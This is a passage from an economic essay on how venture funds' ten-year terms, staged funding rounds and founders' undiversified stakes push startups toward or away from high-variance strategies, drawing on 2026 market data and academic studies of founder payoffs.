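Less money and less advice reduce a startup's chance of success without making a success any larger. If they explain even part of the gap, a fund's limited life can increase the founder's tail risk without anyone choosing a high-variance strategy.

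### Pressure to sell, list or stop

The deadline affects companies already in the fund more directly. Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea (2011) modelled a fund near its end in which the GP knows more about each project than the LPs do and disagrees with them about which to continue. In Yao's summary of the result, ageing funds tend to abandon good projects. This can end a startup that a more patient investor would have kept funding.

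Yao studied American surgical device startups founded between 1986 and 2014 and found that bankruptcies and low-priced sales became significantly more likely when a fund's approaching end left directors with different preferred exit dates. The effect was weaker on boards with experienced venture investors or with independent directors who had founded several companies. It may also be weaker in software, because surgical device companies spend at least $40 million to introduce a new product and often take many years to do it, which is hard to fit into a ten-year fund.

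The need to raise another fund creates a separate time pressure. Gompers (1996) found that companies backed by younger venture firms were more likely to go public. Haran Rosen and colleagues attribute this to younger firms' need for early exits to prove their ability to LPs. This pressure depends on the age of the firm rather than the fund, because an established firm keeps its reputation when it starts a new ten-year fund and so has less to prove.

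Listing too soon tends to cost shareholders money, because young companies usually sell their shares for less than the market would have paid. The GP bears part of this cost but gains a record to show LPs. The founder bears it without that benefit, though a listing gives them shares they can eventually sell. An early listing may therefore be bad for the founder even as it reduces their risk.

Fundraising can also keep a weak startup alive. Chakraborty and Ewens (2018, cited in Haran Rosen et al.) found that venture firms delayed writing down their weaker companies until they had raised the next fund.

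### The deadline in 2026

A fund started in 2016 is reaching its tenth year at a difficult time to sell its companies. Only 18 American venture-backed companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, according to NVCA, while 992 unicorns, private companies worth at least $1 billion, had a combined value of $5.7 trillion. *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a report from the data company PitchBook, found that investors had held nearly half of all unicorns for nine years or more by late 2025.

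Many of these companies could have listed in 2021 but raised more private money instead, often at a higher price than a listing would have brought (Stanford, Zheng and Gao, *Venture Monitor*, 2026). Those that have failed to raise money since then have lost much of their value. The software company Airtable was valued at $11.7 billion in 2021 and sold for $1.28 billion in 2026 (Garfinkle, *The cracks in venture are beginning to show*, 2026).

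A few very large listings make the total value of exits look healthier. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, passing the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The venture firms Menlo and Lightspeed each ended up with a stake worth about $25 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. But shortly before Anthropic's listing, a PitchBook analyst told Garfinkle that the value of exits in 2026, excluding the largest deals, was still as low as in every year since the pandemic.

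Limited partners paid more into American venture funds than they received for four years in a row, and the gap since 2022 had reached about $169 billion by the end of 2025, according to the midyear update to *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, funds at least five years old paid out only 7.4% of the value of their holdings. At that rate, a fund would need more than 13 years to pay out its holdings if their value stayed the same. The estimated rate has since returned to about its long-run average.

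Unsold holdings reached a record $1.02 trillion (GamesBeat, *U.S. Q4 VC investment results should renew optimism for 2026*, 2026). The median fund from each starting year of the past decade had paid its LPs less than they put in (GamesBeat, *Q1 2026 hit big VC records*, 2026), which is normal for a fund started in 2023 but not for one near the end of its term. Private markets as a whole did better, paying investors almost twice as much as they called in the second quarter (Randall, *Private markets hand back nearly $2 for every $1 called in Q2*, 2026).

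China has a similar problem. In mid-2026, private equity and venture funds there held about 11.85 trillion yuan of investments that they needed to exit, and nearly half had reached the end of their term, according to Caixin's *PE/VC基金退出回报低、周期长* (2026). Caixin expects GPs to pass LPs' demands for cash on to founders.

Few startups can meet investors' demands for cash by going public, however bold their plans. An investor who needs cash is more likely to push for a sale, even at a low price, or ask the fund's limited partners for more time. New venture firms have the strongest reason to want a quick success, but they raise a small share of the money. Firms on at least their fourth fund raised 88.2% of the total for American venture funds in the first nine months of 2026, according to NVCA.

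### Giving investors more time

Lerner argued in 2012 that the ten-year cycle distorts what venture capitalists invest in. In a passage that Barrot quotes, he wrote that funds had concentrated on software and social networking, fields "characterized by fast innovation clock speeds". Consistent with this, Barrot found that companies receive their first venture money at an older age in industries where exits take longer.

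A fifteen-year fund could back slower companies, but it would cost LPs more. Five extra years of a 2% fee on $100 million would add $10 million, or less if the fee fell over time. A longer life would also make the GP's carry more valuable, because carry works like an option. A GP whose fund had not yet earned any carry could keep refusing modest acquisition offers in the hope of a huge one, which might hurt a founder who wanted to sell for $50 million.

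Experienced GPs could probably negotiate a longer fund term most easily, but they have mostly kept the usual ten-year term. Barrot found that they shift toward mature companies more sharply than other GPs as their funds age. He suggests this is partly because they run several funds at once and can put young companies into their newer funds. Having several funds reduces the need for longer ones, but mainly at large firms.

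Evergreen funds have no end date. Their investors still need a way to get their money back, and a fund that holds mostly unsold stakes in startups can't repay many of them at once. The fund also has to price shares that rarely trade, and if the price is too high, investors who leave early gain at the expense of those who stay.

A continuation fund gives particular companies more time. The GP sells them from its old fund to a new one that it also manages, and the LPs choose between taking cash and staying invested. This can spare a promising startup a forced sale, but the GP has a conflict of interest over the price because it is on both sides of the deal. The GP may also start earning new carry on gains above that price. If it was already well in profit on the company, it would then be back at the point where variance is most valuable to it.

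Continuation funds are still a small part of the market. Sales organised by GPs, the category that includes them, came to $14.6 billion in the year to March 2026, compared with $97.6 billion in other secondary sales, according to Stanford and colleagues. Those other sales also let an investor with little time left sell its shares to one with more time, but buyers want only a few companies. In May, the top 20 companies made up 81.1% of trading by value on Hiive, a marketplace for private shares. About 34% of the 100 most valuable private companies have held secondary rounds, compared with 1.1% of all venture-backed companies, according to CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1’26* (2026).

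## How the need for the next funding round rewards gambles

A startup usually has to raise more money long before its investors' fund reaches its tenth year. The money from each round lasts only a year or two, and in that time the founders try to reach a milestone, such as a working prototype or their first paying customers. They then go back to investors, who either put in more money at a new price or refuse. A company that has little revenue and gets no new money must find a buyer or close.

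Broughman and Wansley explain that scholars who see investors as monitors count staged financing as one way to keep founders in check. It does stop a founder from spending years of other people's money on a failing idea, but it can also make a gamble the best choice for a founder whose company is doing fairly well.

### What investors learn by paying in stages

Paying in stages lets investors back ideas that would be bad bets if they had to pay the full cost upfront. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, imagine a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It loses $10 on average, so nobody would fund it outright. Suppose that one such project in ten passes an early test, and that those that pass have a 10% chance of success. A project that passes is worth $890 on average after the $110 cost, so the test is worth running at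 any price below $89. If the test costs $40, the project gains $49 on average.

The project still fails 99 times out of 100. In 90 of those cases, though, the investors lose $40 instead of $110, and the founder finds out early and can go back to a paid job. Staging therefore doesn't change the founder's chance of ending with nothing, but it usually reduces the time the founder spends on a project that fails.

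Investors need such tests because they are poor at spotting winners in advance. Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at one successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested with the eventual returns, and found a correlation of only 0.1. Some of the best venture firms also have among the highest rates of abandoning companies, which lets them take on more uncertain ideas.

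The same paper compares startups that received venture money between 1986 and 1997 with other new companies of the same industry, year and size. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, against 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.64 times as many people as the whole venture-backed group had at the start. For the other companies, the figure was 0.67 times. The comparison shows that a slightly higher failure rate can go with far more growth, but it doesn't measure the effect of staging, because venture investors may have picked companies that would have grown anyway.

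When it costs less to test startup ideas, investors test more of them. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, so a web startup no longer had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used this change in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (2018) to study 8,961 American startups that raised their first round between 2002 and 2010. They compared industries that benefited from rented computing, such as software and online retail, with industries that didn't, such as drugs and semiconductors.

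First rounds in the industries that benefited became 15% to 27% smaller, relative to other industries. Investors made more first investments there, joined fewer boards and were less likely to invest again, an approach known as "spray and pray". They also backed younger founders with less experience starting companies, and more of these startups failed.

Higher failure could mean that investors were backing worse companies, or that they were backing more long shots, with a small chance of a large success. To tell these apart, the researchers looked at the step-up, which is a company's value just before a new round divided by its value just after the previous one. In their model, investors compete until they only break even, and a startup that fails its first test is worth nothing. If p is the chance of passing, the company's value after the first round is p times its value before the second,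 so

step-up = 1 / p.

A startup with a 20% chance of reaching the second round will be worth five times as much if it gets there, and one with a 10% chance will be worth ten times as much. Step-ups, the increases in valuation between rounds, rose by 15% to 20% relative to the other industries, which suggests that investors were backing startups less likely to reach the second round. If investors had merely accepted worse companies with the same chance of getting there, step-ups would have stayed about the same.

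So staging can raise the failure rate of venture-backed companies without making any particular company riskier. Many of the founders who failed would otherwise have had no investor at all, so it's hard to say that venture capital harmed them by giving them a try.

### How a cut-off can favour the worse plan

Founders can have a reason to gamble when they know which result will get them the next round and can choose how to pursue it. Suppose a startup will close when its cash runs out unless it would be worth at least $50 million with the money to continue. A safe plan would make it worth $45 million for certain. A risky plan would make it worth either $20 million or $60 million with equal odds, for an average of $40 million. Only the risky plan gives the startup a chance of raising the round, even though its average result is worse.

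If closing leaves the shareholders with nothing, the safe plan pays them nothing and the risky plan pays an average of $30 million, all of it from the half of cases in which the company survives. Investors with many companies would choose the risky plan, and so would a founder who hates risk, because an even chance of keeping a valuable company is better than the certainty of losing it. The cut-off causes the harm, since the founder and the investors would all be better off if the company could continue with the safe plan.

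A cut-off can also make a company too cautious. Suppose another startup's safe plan would make it worth $55 million for certain, while its risky plan would make it worth either $30 million or $100 million with equal odds. The risky plan has the higher average, $65 million, but the company would close if it were worth only $30 million, so the plan is worth $50 million to shareholders, less than the safe plan. The need for another round therefore rewards gambling mainly in companies that expect to fall short, much as carried interest does in funds that have not yet made a profit.

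### What happens to a company that falls short

The example makes the strong assumption that nobody will buy or refinance a company worth $45 million. An investor who rejects a $50 million valuation might still accept a lower one. In the model of staged funding in *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018), competing investors refuse a company only if its expected payoff is less than the money it still has to raise. If the company needed $10 million, they would ask for about 22% of it if it were worth $45 million including the new money, and about 17% if it were worth $60 million. The founder would give up only a few more percentage points of the company after the weaker result, and so would have no reason to risk the whole company to avoid it.

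Real companies probably fall somewhere between the two cases. Let r be the share of its worth that a company's shareholders recover if it misses the cut-off, by selling it for instance. In millions of dollars, the plans are then worth

safe plan = 45r

risky plan = 30 + 10r.

| Share of worth recovered | Safe plan | Risky plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $30 million |
| 50% | $22.5 million | $35 million |
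| 70% | $31.5 million | $37 million |
| About 86% | $38.6 million | $38.6 million |
| All | $45 million | $40 million |

The safe plan is better only if shareholders can recover more than about 86% of the company's worth. The distortion shrinks steadily as recovery improves, but even a 15% discount keeps the worse plan ahead. A founder who dislikes risk would switch to the safe plan at a lower recovery rate, since it now pays something for certain.

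The cut-off may also be less sharp than in the example. If a $45 million company might still raise the round, but would close with nothing if it didn't, the safe plan would be better if its chance of raising the round were above two-thirds.

Existing investors often decide which of these cases applies, because they can keep a company going when outsiders won't. Haran Rosen and colleagues found that they are less likely to do so if their fund was already old when it first invested. Kerr and colleagues describe pressures both to keep funding a company and to close it. An investor may keep funding a weak company to earn a reputation for being friendly to founders. Venture capitalists have long warned each other against putting more money into failing companies, and they bring a new investor into each round partly to guard against this. But an investor may also shut down a company that is unlikely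 to produce a very high return, even when closing it isn't best for the company. A business worth a steady $45 million could be closed for this reason.

Keeping more companies alive could also prevent the most radical ones from starting. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* that an investor who promises to tolerate failure has to be paid for it, and that the price rises with how experimental the project is, until the most radical projects can't afford it. If every investor made that promise to attract founders, nobody would be left to fund those projects. Founders with moderately risky ideas would still gain from a gentler cut-off.

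### Discounts and step-ups in 2026

Secondary-market prices roughly indicate what shareholders can recover without a new round. On the trading platform Forge, shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 had a median discount of 59.1%. Dina reports from PitchBook's figures that the median discount was 54.1% for companies that last raised in 2022 and 4.7% for those that last raised in 2025, and that there was no discount for those that last raised in 2026.

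At a 59.1% discount, the safe plan in the example would be worth about $18 million and the risky one about $34 million. At 4.7%, the safe plan would be worth more, at about $43 million compared with $39.5 million. These discounts are an imperfect guide to r, because part of each may reflect value the company has lost since its last round. They also come from sales of small blocks of shares, whose buyers get limited information, whereas the buyer of a whole company can inspect it properly.

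PitchBook's explanation is that an old round leaves buyers without a recent price to go by. If so, a new round funds the company and also sets a price at which founders, employees and early investors can sell some shares. That is another reason to do whatever it takes to raise one.

Successful companies also face higher expectations in AI than in other fields. The median step-up in 2026 was 2.2 times for AI companies and 1.6 times for others. If investors valued a startup at $50 million after its last round, it would need to be worth $110 million before the next one to match the median AI company, but only $80 million to match the median company in other fields. A startup can fall short of the median and still raise money, but these figures suggest what a later investor might regard as ordinary progress.

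Step-ups rise when a company's revenue grows faster than expected or when investors become keener on a whole field, and both have happened in AI. The formula that step-ups equal 1/p, where p is the chance of reaching the next round, ignores these causes. Applied to the medians, it would imply a chance of about 45% for an AI company and 63% for other companies, but these figures shouldn't be taken literally. The medians also leave out every company that failed to raise another round, so they can't be used to work out how many gambled and lost.

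Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of American venture dollars in the first half of 2026, leaving an eighth for all smaller rounds. A few giant deals account for much of this, so the split doesn't prove that a typical startup found it harder to raise money. But record venture investment doesn't mean that much of the money is available for a $10 million round.

### Making the milestone look better

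Instead of gambling, a founder who is about to miss a milestone can make the results look better than they are. The company might offer steep discounts to sign up customers before the end of the quarter, or put off repairs that don't show in a demonstration. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, call this window dressing and show that it follows from the investor's right to abandon the project, because the investor is less likely to do so when short-term results look good.

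As a remedy, they propose a security that the investor can convert into a large share of the company. A founder who exaggerates the results then makes conversion more likely, and so risks giving up a large part of the business. With the right terms, the founder does better not to exaggerate.

This works when the investor who holds the security is also the one the founder wants to impress. But the next round often comes from a new investor, and the earlier investor benefits if the new one pays too much. Preferred stock in a typical startup may therefore do little to discourage window dressing aimed at outsiders, and the earlier investor has no obvious reason to expose it.

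It's also unclear whether staging causes more manipulation overall. In the theoretical model in *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015), total manipulation can be higher or lower with two short financing rounds than with one long one. Window dressing is different from a high-variance strategy, since a quarter of heavily discounted sales may waste money without making a huge success more likely. It becomes dangerous to outsiders when a funding milestone depends on a product being ready, as one did for part of an investment in the self-driving car company Cruise.

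### When founders fear there will be no next round

The example has so far assumed that a company that reaches the cut-off will get its money. But investors sometimes withdraw from a whole field, and then even a $60 million company may find no one to fund it. This risk makes gambling less attractive, because the company may not survive even if the gamble succeeds. Suppose that shareholders in the example recover 70% of the company's worth if it gets no new funding. The safe plan would then be better if the chance that investors would fund even a $60 million company were less than about 39%.

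Investors who expect money to be scarce later become more cautious about what they fund now. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf model investors who respond to this risk by moving to less innovative companies. Giving an innovative company more money at the start could protect it, but investors would lose some of the benefit of being able to stop funding it later. Kerr and colleagues summarise research showing that startups that first raise money in boom years fail most often, but that the successful ones are worth more at exit. This suggests that investors make bolder investments when money is plentiful.

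Founders seem to react in the same way. In *Financing Risk and Entrepreneurial Activity*, Chen (2025) studied 148,880 American venture-backed startups between 2000 and 2023. Chen used a language model to rate newspaper articles for signs that a company might struggle to raise money, then trained smaller models on those ratings to score 4.1 million articles about the startups. This measure of worry fell sharply when a company raised a round, but returned to its old level within two quarters.

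Chen separated the fear of a funding shortage from a company's own troubles by using changes in that fear that followed swings in economic uncertainty, such as volatile oil prices. The main tests covered companies that had raised money within the previous six quarters, so most were not yet short of cash. When the estimated probability of future funding trouble rose by ten percentage points, these companies produced 8% fewer patents, and most of the decline was in breakthrough inventions. Their employment grew 19.9% more slowly, and they registered 9.2% fewer trademarks for new products.

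Although these founders played safe, the same increase in worry raised their startups' chance of failure by 0.55 percentage points a quarter, which is nearly three times the usual rate. Chen's model could explain this. A startup has to reach a certain value to raise its next round, as in the $50 million example, but founders who fear a shortage cut back on ambitious plans and so become less likely to reach it. If that is right, some founders take too little risk for their own good, and an investor who pushed them to be bolder might be helping them.

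This is the best evidence against the claim that needing another round makes startups gamble, but it has two weaknesses. First, economic uncertainty can make a company delay hiring and research even if its funding is secure, for instance because its customers are delaying purchases. Chen controls for the general direction of the economy, which doesn't fully remove this problem. Second, the outcomes measure expensive ambition more than risk. A startup that dropped its research to rush out an unfinished product would file fewer patents and might hire fewer people, so it would look cautious in these data despite taking a bigger gamble.

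Founders could reduce the pressure by raising enough for several years at once. Roth describes the tradeoffs. A company with plenty of money can hire more cheaply, because employees feel secure, and it spends less time on fundraising. But if the results are bad, investors can't easily get their money back, and the founder may spend it on a hopeless project. The less investors would learn from the first year's results, the more sense it makes to pay most of the money early.

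More money at the start doesn't necessarily make a company more patient. An article in Harvard Business Review (2025) describes Color Labs, a photo-sharing company that raised $41 million before launching its app in 2011. It expanded quickly instead of improving the product, and closed within two years. The article also reports an analysis of 11,853 American technology companies, in which large early investments were often associated with fewer unusual combinations of technologies, while later funding was associated with continued experimentation.

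### Growing before the product is ready

Rapid expansion is one of the clearest ways to gamble on the next round, since growth is easy to show investors and expensive to reverse. In *When do startups scale?*, Lee and Kim (2024) studied how startups fare when they expand early, using 6.3 million job advertisements from more than 38,000 American startups founded after 2010. They took a company's first advertisement for a manager or salesperson as the sign that it had begun to scale, which happened after four years on average.

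Startups that scaled within six to twelve months of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail than those that scaled later, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal. If half of the later scalers failed, for example, 60% to 70% of the early scalers would. Lee and Kim found no evidence that early scalers were more likely to be bought or to go public. The link between early scaling and failure was especially strong for platform companies, which connect groups of users, even though people usually cite platforms when they argue for growing as fast as possible.

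Early scalers were also less likely to run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Lee and Kim think these companies commit to an idea before learning whether it works. This would undo the main benefit of staging, because investors can't learn much from a test if the company has already spent the money as though it had passed.

The study doesn't establish that early scaling caused the failures. Founders who hire salespeople in their first year may be less careful in other ways, or may face tougher competition. The Strategic Management Society's *Ready to scale your startup* notes that startups with no competitors when they entered a market tended to scale later, so the early and late groups already differed before they scaled. Counting exits also leaves out their size. If early scaling made a startup no more likely to exit but ten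 times as valuable when it did, it could still be a good investment for a fund.

The study also doesn't show that investors or the next round were responsible. Lee recalls that the investors in a startup he had in college told him to move fast and outpace his competitors, which he did until the company collapsed. But he also describes founders who get excited by early demand, use it to raise money and then hire too many people. In that account, the founders expand because they have just raised a round, not because they are desperate for another. A better test of whether the need for money makes startups gamble would be to compare similar companies with three months and fifteen months of cash left.

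## What a risky stake is worth to a founder

A founder can't spread risk over many companies as a venture fund can, and an extra million dollars matters far more to a founder whose company has failed than to one whose company has made them rich. Because each extra dollar is worth less to someone the more they already have, a bet with fair odds can still be bad for whoever takes it.

Suppose someone with $500,000 has an even chance of winning or losing $400,000. The bet costs nothing on average, but it leaves them with either $900,000 or $100,000, and most people would refuse it. Economists measure the strength of this dislike by relative risk aversion, usually written γ. When a person's wealth doubles, the value they put on one more dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. It doesn't fall at all if γ is 0, but it halves if γ is 1 and drops to a quarter if γ is 2. The satisfaction, or utility, that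 a person gets from wealth w is then

u(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ), or ln(w) if γ = 1.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that a person would accept in its place. If someone with wealth w has a chance p of winning X and otherwise wins nothing, it is the sum C that solves

u(w + C) = p × u(w + X) + (1 − p) × u(w).

The same method works for losses. With a risk aversion of 1, the even chance of winning or losing $400,000 is as bad as losing $200,000 for certain. With a risk aversion of 2, it is as bad as losing $320,000 for certain.

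### The founder's view of the $50 million offer

In the example of the startup with a $50 million offer, we assume the founder owns 20% of the company and has $0.5 million of other wealth. For simplicity, we ignore taxes, the years of waiting and the investors' liquidation preference. Selling pays the founder $10 million. Carrying on has a 5% chance of paying $400 million and otherwise pays nothing, for an average of $20 million.

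With a risk aversion of 1, the formula becomes

0.5 + C = 0.5^0.95 × 400.5^0.05 ≈ 0.70,

so the gamble is worth about $0.2 million to the founder, a fiftieth of what the sale would pay. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of risk aversion. It also gives the lowest price at which the founder would sell the company, and the chance of success that would persuade them to refuse $50 million.

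| Risk aversion | Value of carrying on | Lowest acceptable price for the company | Chance of success needed to refuse $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $100 million | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | $2.3 million | $11.5 million | 13% |
| 1 | $0.2 million | $1 million | 46% |
| 2 | $0.03 million | $0.13 million | 95% |

A diversified investor acts as if its risk aversion were zero and would refuse any offer below $100 million. A founder with a risk aversion of 1 would accept anything above about $1 million, so the two would disagree about every offer in between. If the investor owned a fifth of the company and blocked a $50 million sale, it would gain $10 million on average, while the founder would lose the equivalent of about $9.8 million in cash.

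If the chance of success were only 1%, both would want to sell, so the founder's dislike of risk matters most for gambles that are good for shareholders as a group.

A bigger prize would do little to change the founder's mind. With a risk aversion of 2, a 5% chance of any sum, however large, is worth less than $27,000 to someone with $0.5 million, because the 95% chance of winning nothing dominates the calculation. Other wealth raises the gamble's value, but slowly. A founder with a risk aversion of 1 and $5 million in the bank would value the gamble at $1.2 million, and would need about $148 million to refuse the offer. A founder with only $0.5 million would refuse the offer if their risk aversion were below about 0.2.

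These results assume that one number describes a person's attitude to money from $500,000 to $400 million. That is hard to test, since few people face choices across that range. But the founder would prefer the sale under any of the usual values for that number.

### What founders have received

Startups can end in many ways, so valuing a founder's stake requires data on what founders actually received. Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, were the first to measure this for venture-backed companies. Founders received an average of $5.8 million at exit, but almost three-quarters received nothing and a few received more than a billion dollars. For a founder with a risk aversion of 2, starting a company was worth only slightly more than keeping a safe salaried job.

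An earlier version of the paper, Hall and Woodward (2008), gives the method in detail, with a lower average payoff of $4.4 million. It models a founder who starts with $1 million and earns $150,000 a year at the startup, instead of $300,000 in an ordinary job. Each year the company has some chance of exiting. Until it does, the founder lives on salary and savings, because the model doesn't allow borrowing against the shares. The certainty equivalent is the most a person would pay at the outset to swap the job for the startup. It is $4.4 million for someone indifferent to risk, $1.2 million with a risk aversion of 0.9 and $0.2 million with a risk aversion of 2. If the ordinary job paid $600,000, the person with a risk aversion of 2 would have to be paid $1.7 million to make the swap.

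This leaves room for a bargain. A diversified investor could pay the founder something in the likely event of failure, in return for part of the fortune in the unlikely event of success, and both would be better off. Hall and Woodward argue that venture capitalists refuse because the founder's exposure is what makes them work hard, and because founders with weak ideas would be the keenest to insure themselves. (Some investors do now let founders sell a few shares early.)

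The newest estimates are much lower. In *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (2025, revised July 2026), a study of capital gains taxes, Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues collected data on 157,669 American startups and 248,454 founders from 1987 to 2025. They calculated how much each funding round diluted the founders, subtracted what investors could claim first, and used stock-market filings to estimate how founders divided the rest.

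An estimated 88% of founders receive nothing at exit, and the top 1% take 79% of the total value. In 81% of companies, no founder receives anything, either because the company fails or because investors take the whole sale price. Even when there is money for the founders, an individual founder has a 39% chance of having left without any shares. Across all founders, the average payoff is $5.6 million after tax. Among the 12% who receive anything, the average is $47.3 million, but the median is $4.8 million.

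Azevedo and colleagues value these payoffs by asking how large a pay cut someone would accept to become a founder. With about a 6.2% chance of an exit each year, a year's work earns an average of $350,095 in future exit money, and a person indifferent to risk would give up that much salary for it. Someone with a risk aversion of 0.9, household wealth of $246,000 and a job paying $115,000 after tax would give up only $28,197, or 8.1% of the average payoff. With a risk aversion of 2, that share falls to 2.9%.

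Most of the discount comes from the high chance of getting nothing. In a simplified version of the model where every successful founder receives the same $47.3 million, a person with a risk aversion of 1 would value the payoff at no more than about 16% of its average. The rest comes from the large differences in what successful founders receive, the uncertain wait for an exit and the inability to borrow in the meantime.

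### Why the newer estimates are lower

Hall and Woodward's average payoff of $5.8 million is worth about $9.2 million in 2025 dollars, so the two averages are less alike than they look. Azevedo and colleagues also repeated the older calculation with their own data. The results below are for someone who has about $1.6 million in savings and could earn $307,320 a year after tax in an ordinary job.

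| Risk aversion | Hall and Woodward | Azevedo and colleagues, companies founded 1987–2008 | Azevedo and colleagues, companies founded 1987–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9.2 million | $5.5 million | $2.0 million |
| 0.9 | $1.4 million | −$0.4 million | −$0.8 million |
| 2 | $0.3 million | −$1.1 million | −$1.2 million |

Founders have done worse in recent years, but the middle column shows that this explains only part of the gap. Azevedo and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to failures missing from the older records. For the years both studies cover, the new data include 34,356 companies and the old data 22,004. Only 31% of exits in the new data had any value, against 50% in the old. Companies founded before 1995 also appear far more valuable than later ones of the same age, even among those that exited long after the dot-com crash, as one would expect if early databases mostly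 recorded successes.

Better data coverage has continued to lower estimates of what a founder's stake is worth. The November 2025 version of the study by Azevedo and colleagues covers about 96,000 startups, and 84% of founders received nothing. A person with a risk aversion of 1 would value the payoff at 13% of its average.

Some of the assumptions behind the new figures probably make founders look poorer than they are. The researchers assume that founders who left early received nothing, although most of Facebook's founders left before it went public and all of them became rich. If every departed founder had received something, the share with nothing would be 81% instead of 88%. The researchers also count a company as closed if it has raised no money for five years, which could include a profitable business that no longer needs investors. Other errors make founders look richer, since databases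 still miss some failures and some of the funding rounds that diluted founders. The exact percentages may change again, but unless the errors are very large, the typical founder's shares are worth far less than the average founder's.

### How salary changes the calculation

Founding a company can be worthwhile even if the shares are worth little to the founder, as long as the salary is good enough. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2019), in *Founder-CEO Compensation and Non-Diversifiable Risk*, argue that earlier work missed this by assuming that founders earn a low, flat salary until the exit. In the 2015 and 2017 surveys of startup pay that they used, founders who ran companies with no revenue earned less than $115,000 a year on average, while those who ran companies with revenue of up to $10 million earned nearly $250,000.

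The low pay also tends to end quickly. Within three years of starting, 80% of founder-CEOs had either left or reached the milestones that bring higher pay. When Ewens and colleagues added the rising salaries to Hall and Woodward's model, the certainty equivalent became positive for nearly all reasonably risk-averse people. They estimated that fewer than 1% of the population would do worse by founding a venture-backed technology company than by staying in a job.

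This is the best reply to the claim that founders accept a bad deal, but the researchers later narrowed it. *The Evolution of CEO Compensation in Venture Capital Backed Startups* (Ewens, Nanda and Stanton, 2020) referred only to a substantial share of potential founders. The 2023 revision, *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship*, found that pay rises once a startup has its first product. Founder-CEOs earned $85,000 a year before they had a product and $165,000 once they had one but no revenue. People who had earned less than $150,000 in their old job had little to fear from the switch, but the risk still deterred about 15% of those earning more than $225,000. Someone with a $600,000 salary would need $3.1 million in savings to make founding a company worthwhile.

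They also tested whether people respond to this risk. When rented computing made it faster to build software after 2006, founders in the affected industries could expect to reach the higher salary sooner. The number of founders who had probably earned more than $225,000 in their previous job rose by over 70% in those industries and hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers estimated earnings from job titles, and cheaper computing may have attracted high earners for other reasons. Still, this is some of the only evidence from real choices, rather than models, that the risk founders bear affects what they do.

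The salary figures have limits too. The surveys compare different companies at different stages rather than following each founder's pay over time. Founders with a product might be paid more because they run better companies, although Ewens and colleagues still found a 42% rise when they compared them with only the best-paid founders who had no product. Founders also collect the salary only while they keep the job, and their chance of losing it rises from about 1.2% to 5.8% a year once the company has a product. The surveys contain little information about co-founders who aren't chief executive. And the model used exit values for companies founded between 1987 and 2006, when founders did much better than they have since.

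Even so, the two sets of findings are closer than they look. In Azevedo and colleagues' model, the person with a $115,000 job would become a founder for about $87,000 a year after tax. Founders in the surveys earned $85,000 before they had a product. That is roughly $113,000 in today's money, which probably leaves a little under $87,000 after tax. By this rough calculation, a typical qualified professional would at first find founding a company about as attractive as keeping the job, and would be better off once the company had a product. A person with a risk aversion of 2 would want about $105,000 after tax, so would start out worse off.

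So for many people, founding a company is a reasonable deal mainly because it pays a reasonable salary. If we judge the whole deal on the day founders sign it, this weakens the argument's sixth premise, that founders take more risk than is best for their own welfare. But the salary doesn't make the shares worth more to them, and even a $240,000 salary is small compared with the $10 million that the founder in the example could get from a sale.

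### Careers after failure and rewards other than money

A founder whose company fails can usually find another job. Ewens and colleagues mention, but don't report in full, an analysis that found no systematic pay penalty for founders who went back to ordinary employment. Their later work found that the jobs people held before and after founding a company had similar average pay. This evidence comes from job titles, so it would miss a former founder who earned less than colleagues with the same title or who spent a year looking for work.

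Good job prospects are a form of wealth, so they make the gamble less frightening. Suppose the founder in the example could expect future earnings worth $3 million today, whatever happened to the company. Carrying on would then be worth about $0.9 million with a risk aversion of 1, up from $0.2 million, and about $0.18 million with a risk aversion of 2. Both are large increases, but the founder would still be much better off taking the $10 million.

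Future earnings are also less useful than savings, since a founder can't easily spend them in advance. A founder who runs out of savings while waiting for an exit may struggle financially, even with excellent career prospects. In Hall and Woodward's model, founders run down their savings for about a decade if no exit comes, then live paycheque to paycheque.

Many founders also value things these calculations leave out, such as being in charge or seeing an idea succeed. Hall and Woodward suggest that people who dislike working in a hierarchy will start companies even when a job would pay better. They also expect founders to be more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than other people, which would make the gamble look better to them than it does in the table.

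For the founder with a risk aversion of 1 and $0.5 million, these rewards would have to be worth about $8.2 million to justify refusing the $50 million offer. Some founders may care that much about their company. But a founder can enjoy being in charge only while the company survives, so someone who loves the work might refuse both the sale and the gamble, and try to keep a modest business going for years.

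### Starting a company and gambling with it

All these studies estimate the value of becoming a founder. The argument about venture funds is about a later decision, when the founder already has a company and must choose between a safer plan and a riskier one. A low value for becoming a founder doesn't show which plan the founder would choose.

The discount depends on the gamble. Azevedo and colleagues' 8.1% is an average over everything that can happen to a startup, so applying it to a particular plan would be a mistake. In the sale example, the founder with a risk aversion of 1 values a 5% chance of $400 million at 1% of its average payoff. A 50% chance of $40 million has the same average payoff, $20 million, but that founder would value it at $4 million, or 20% of the average.

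A risk-averse founder has reason to prefer the safer plan only if it leaves them something worth protecting. It may not if the plan would cause the company to miss its next funding round and close.

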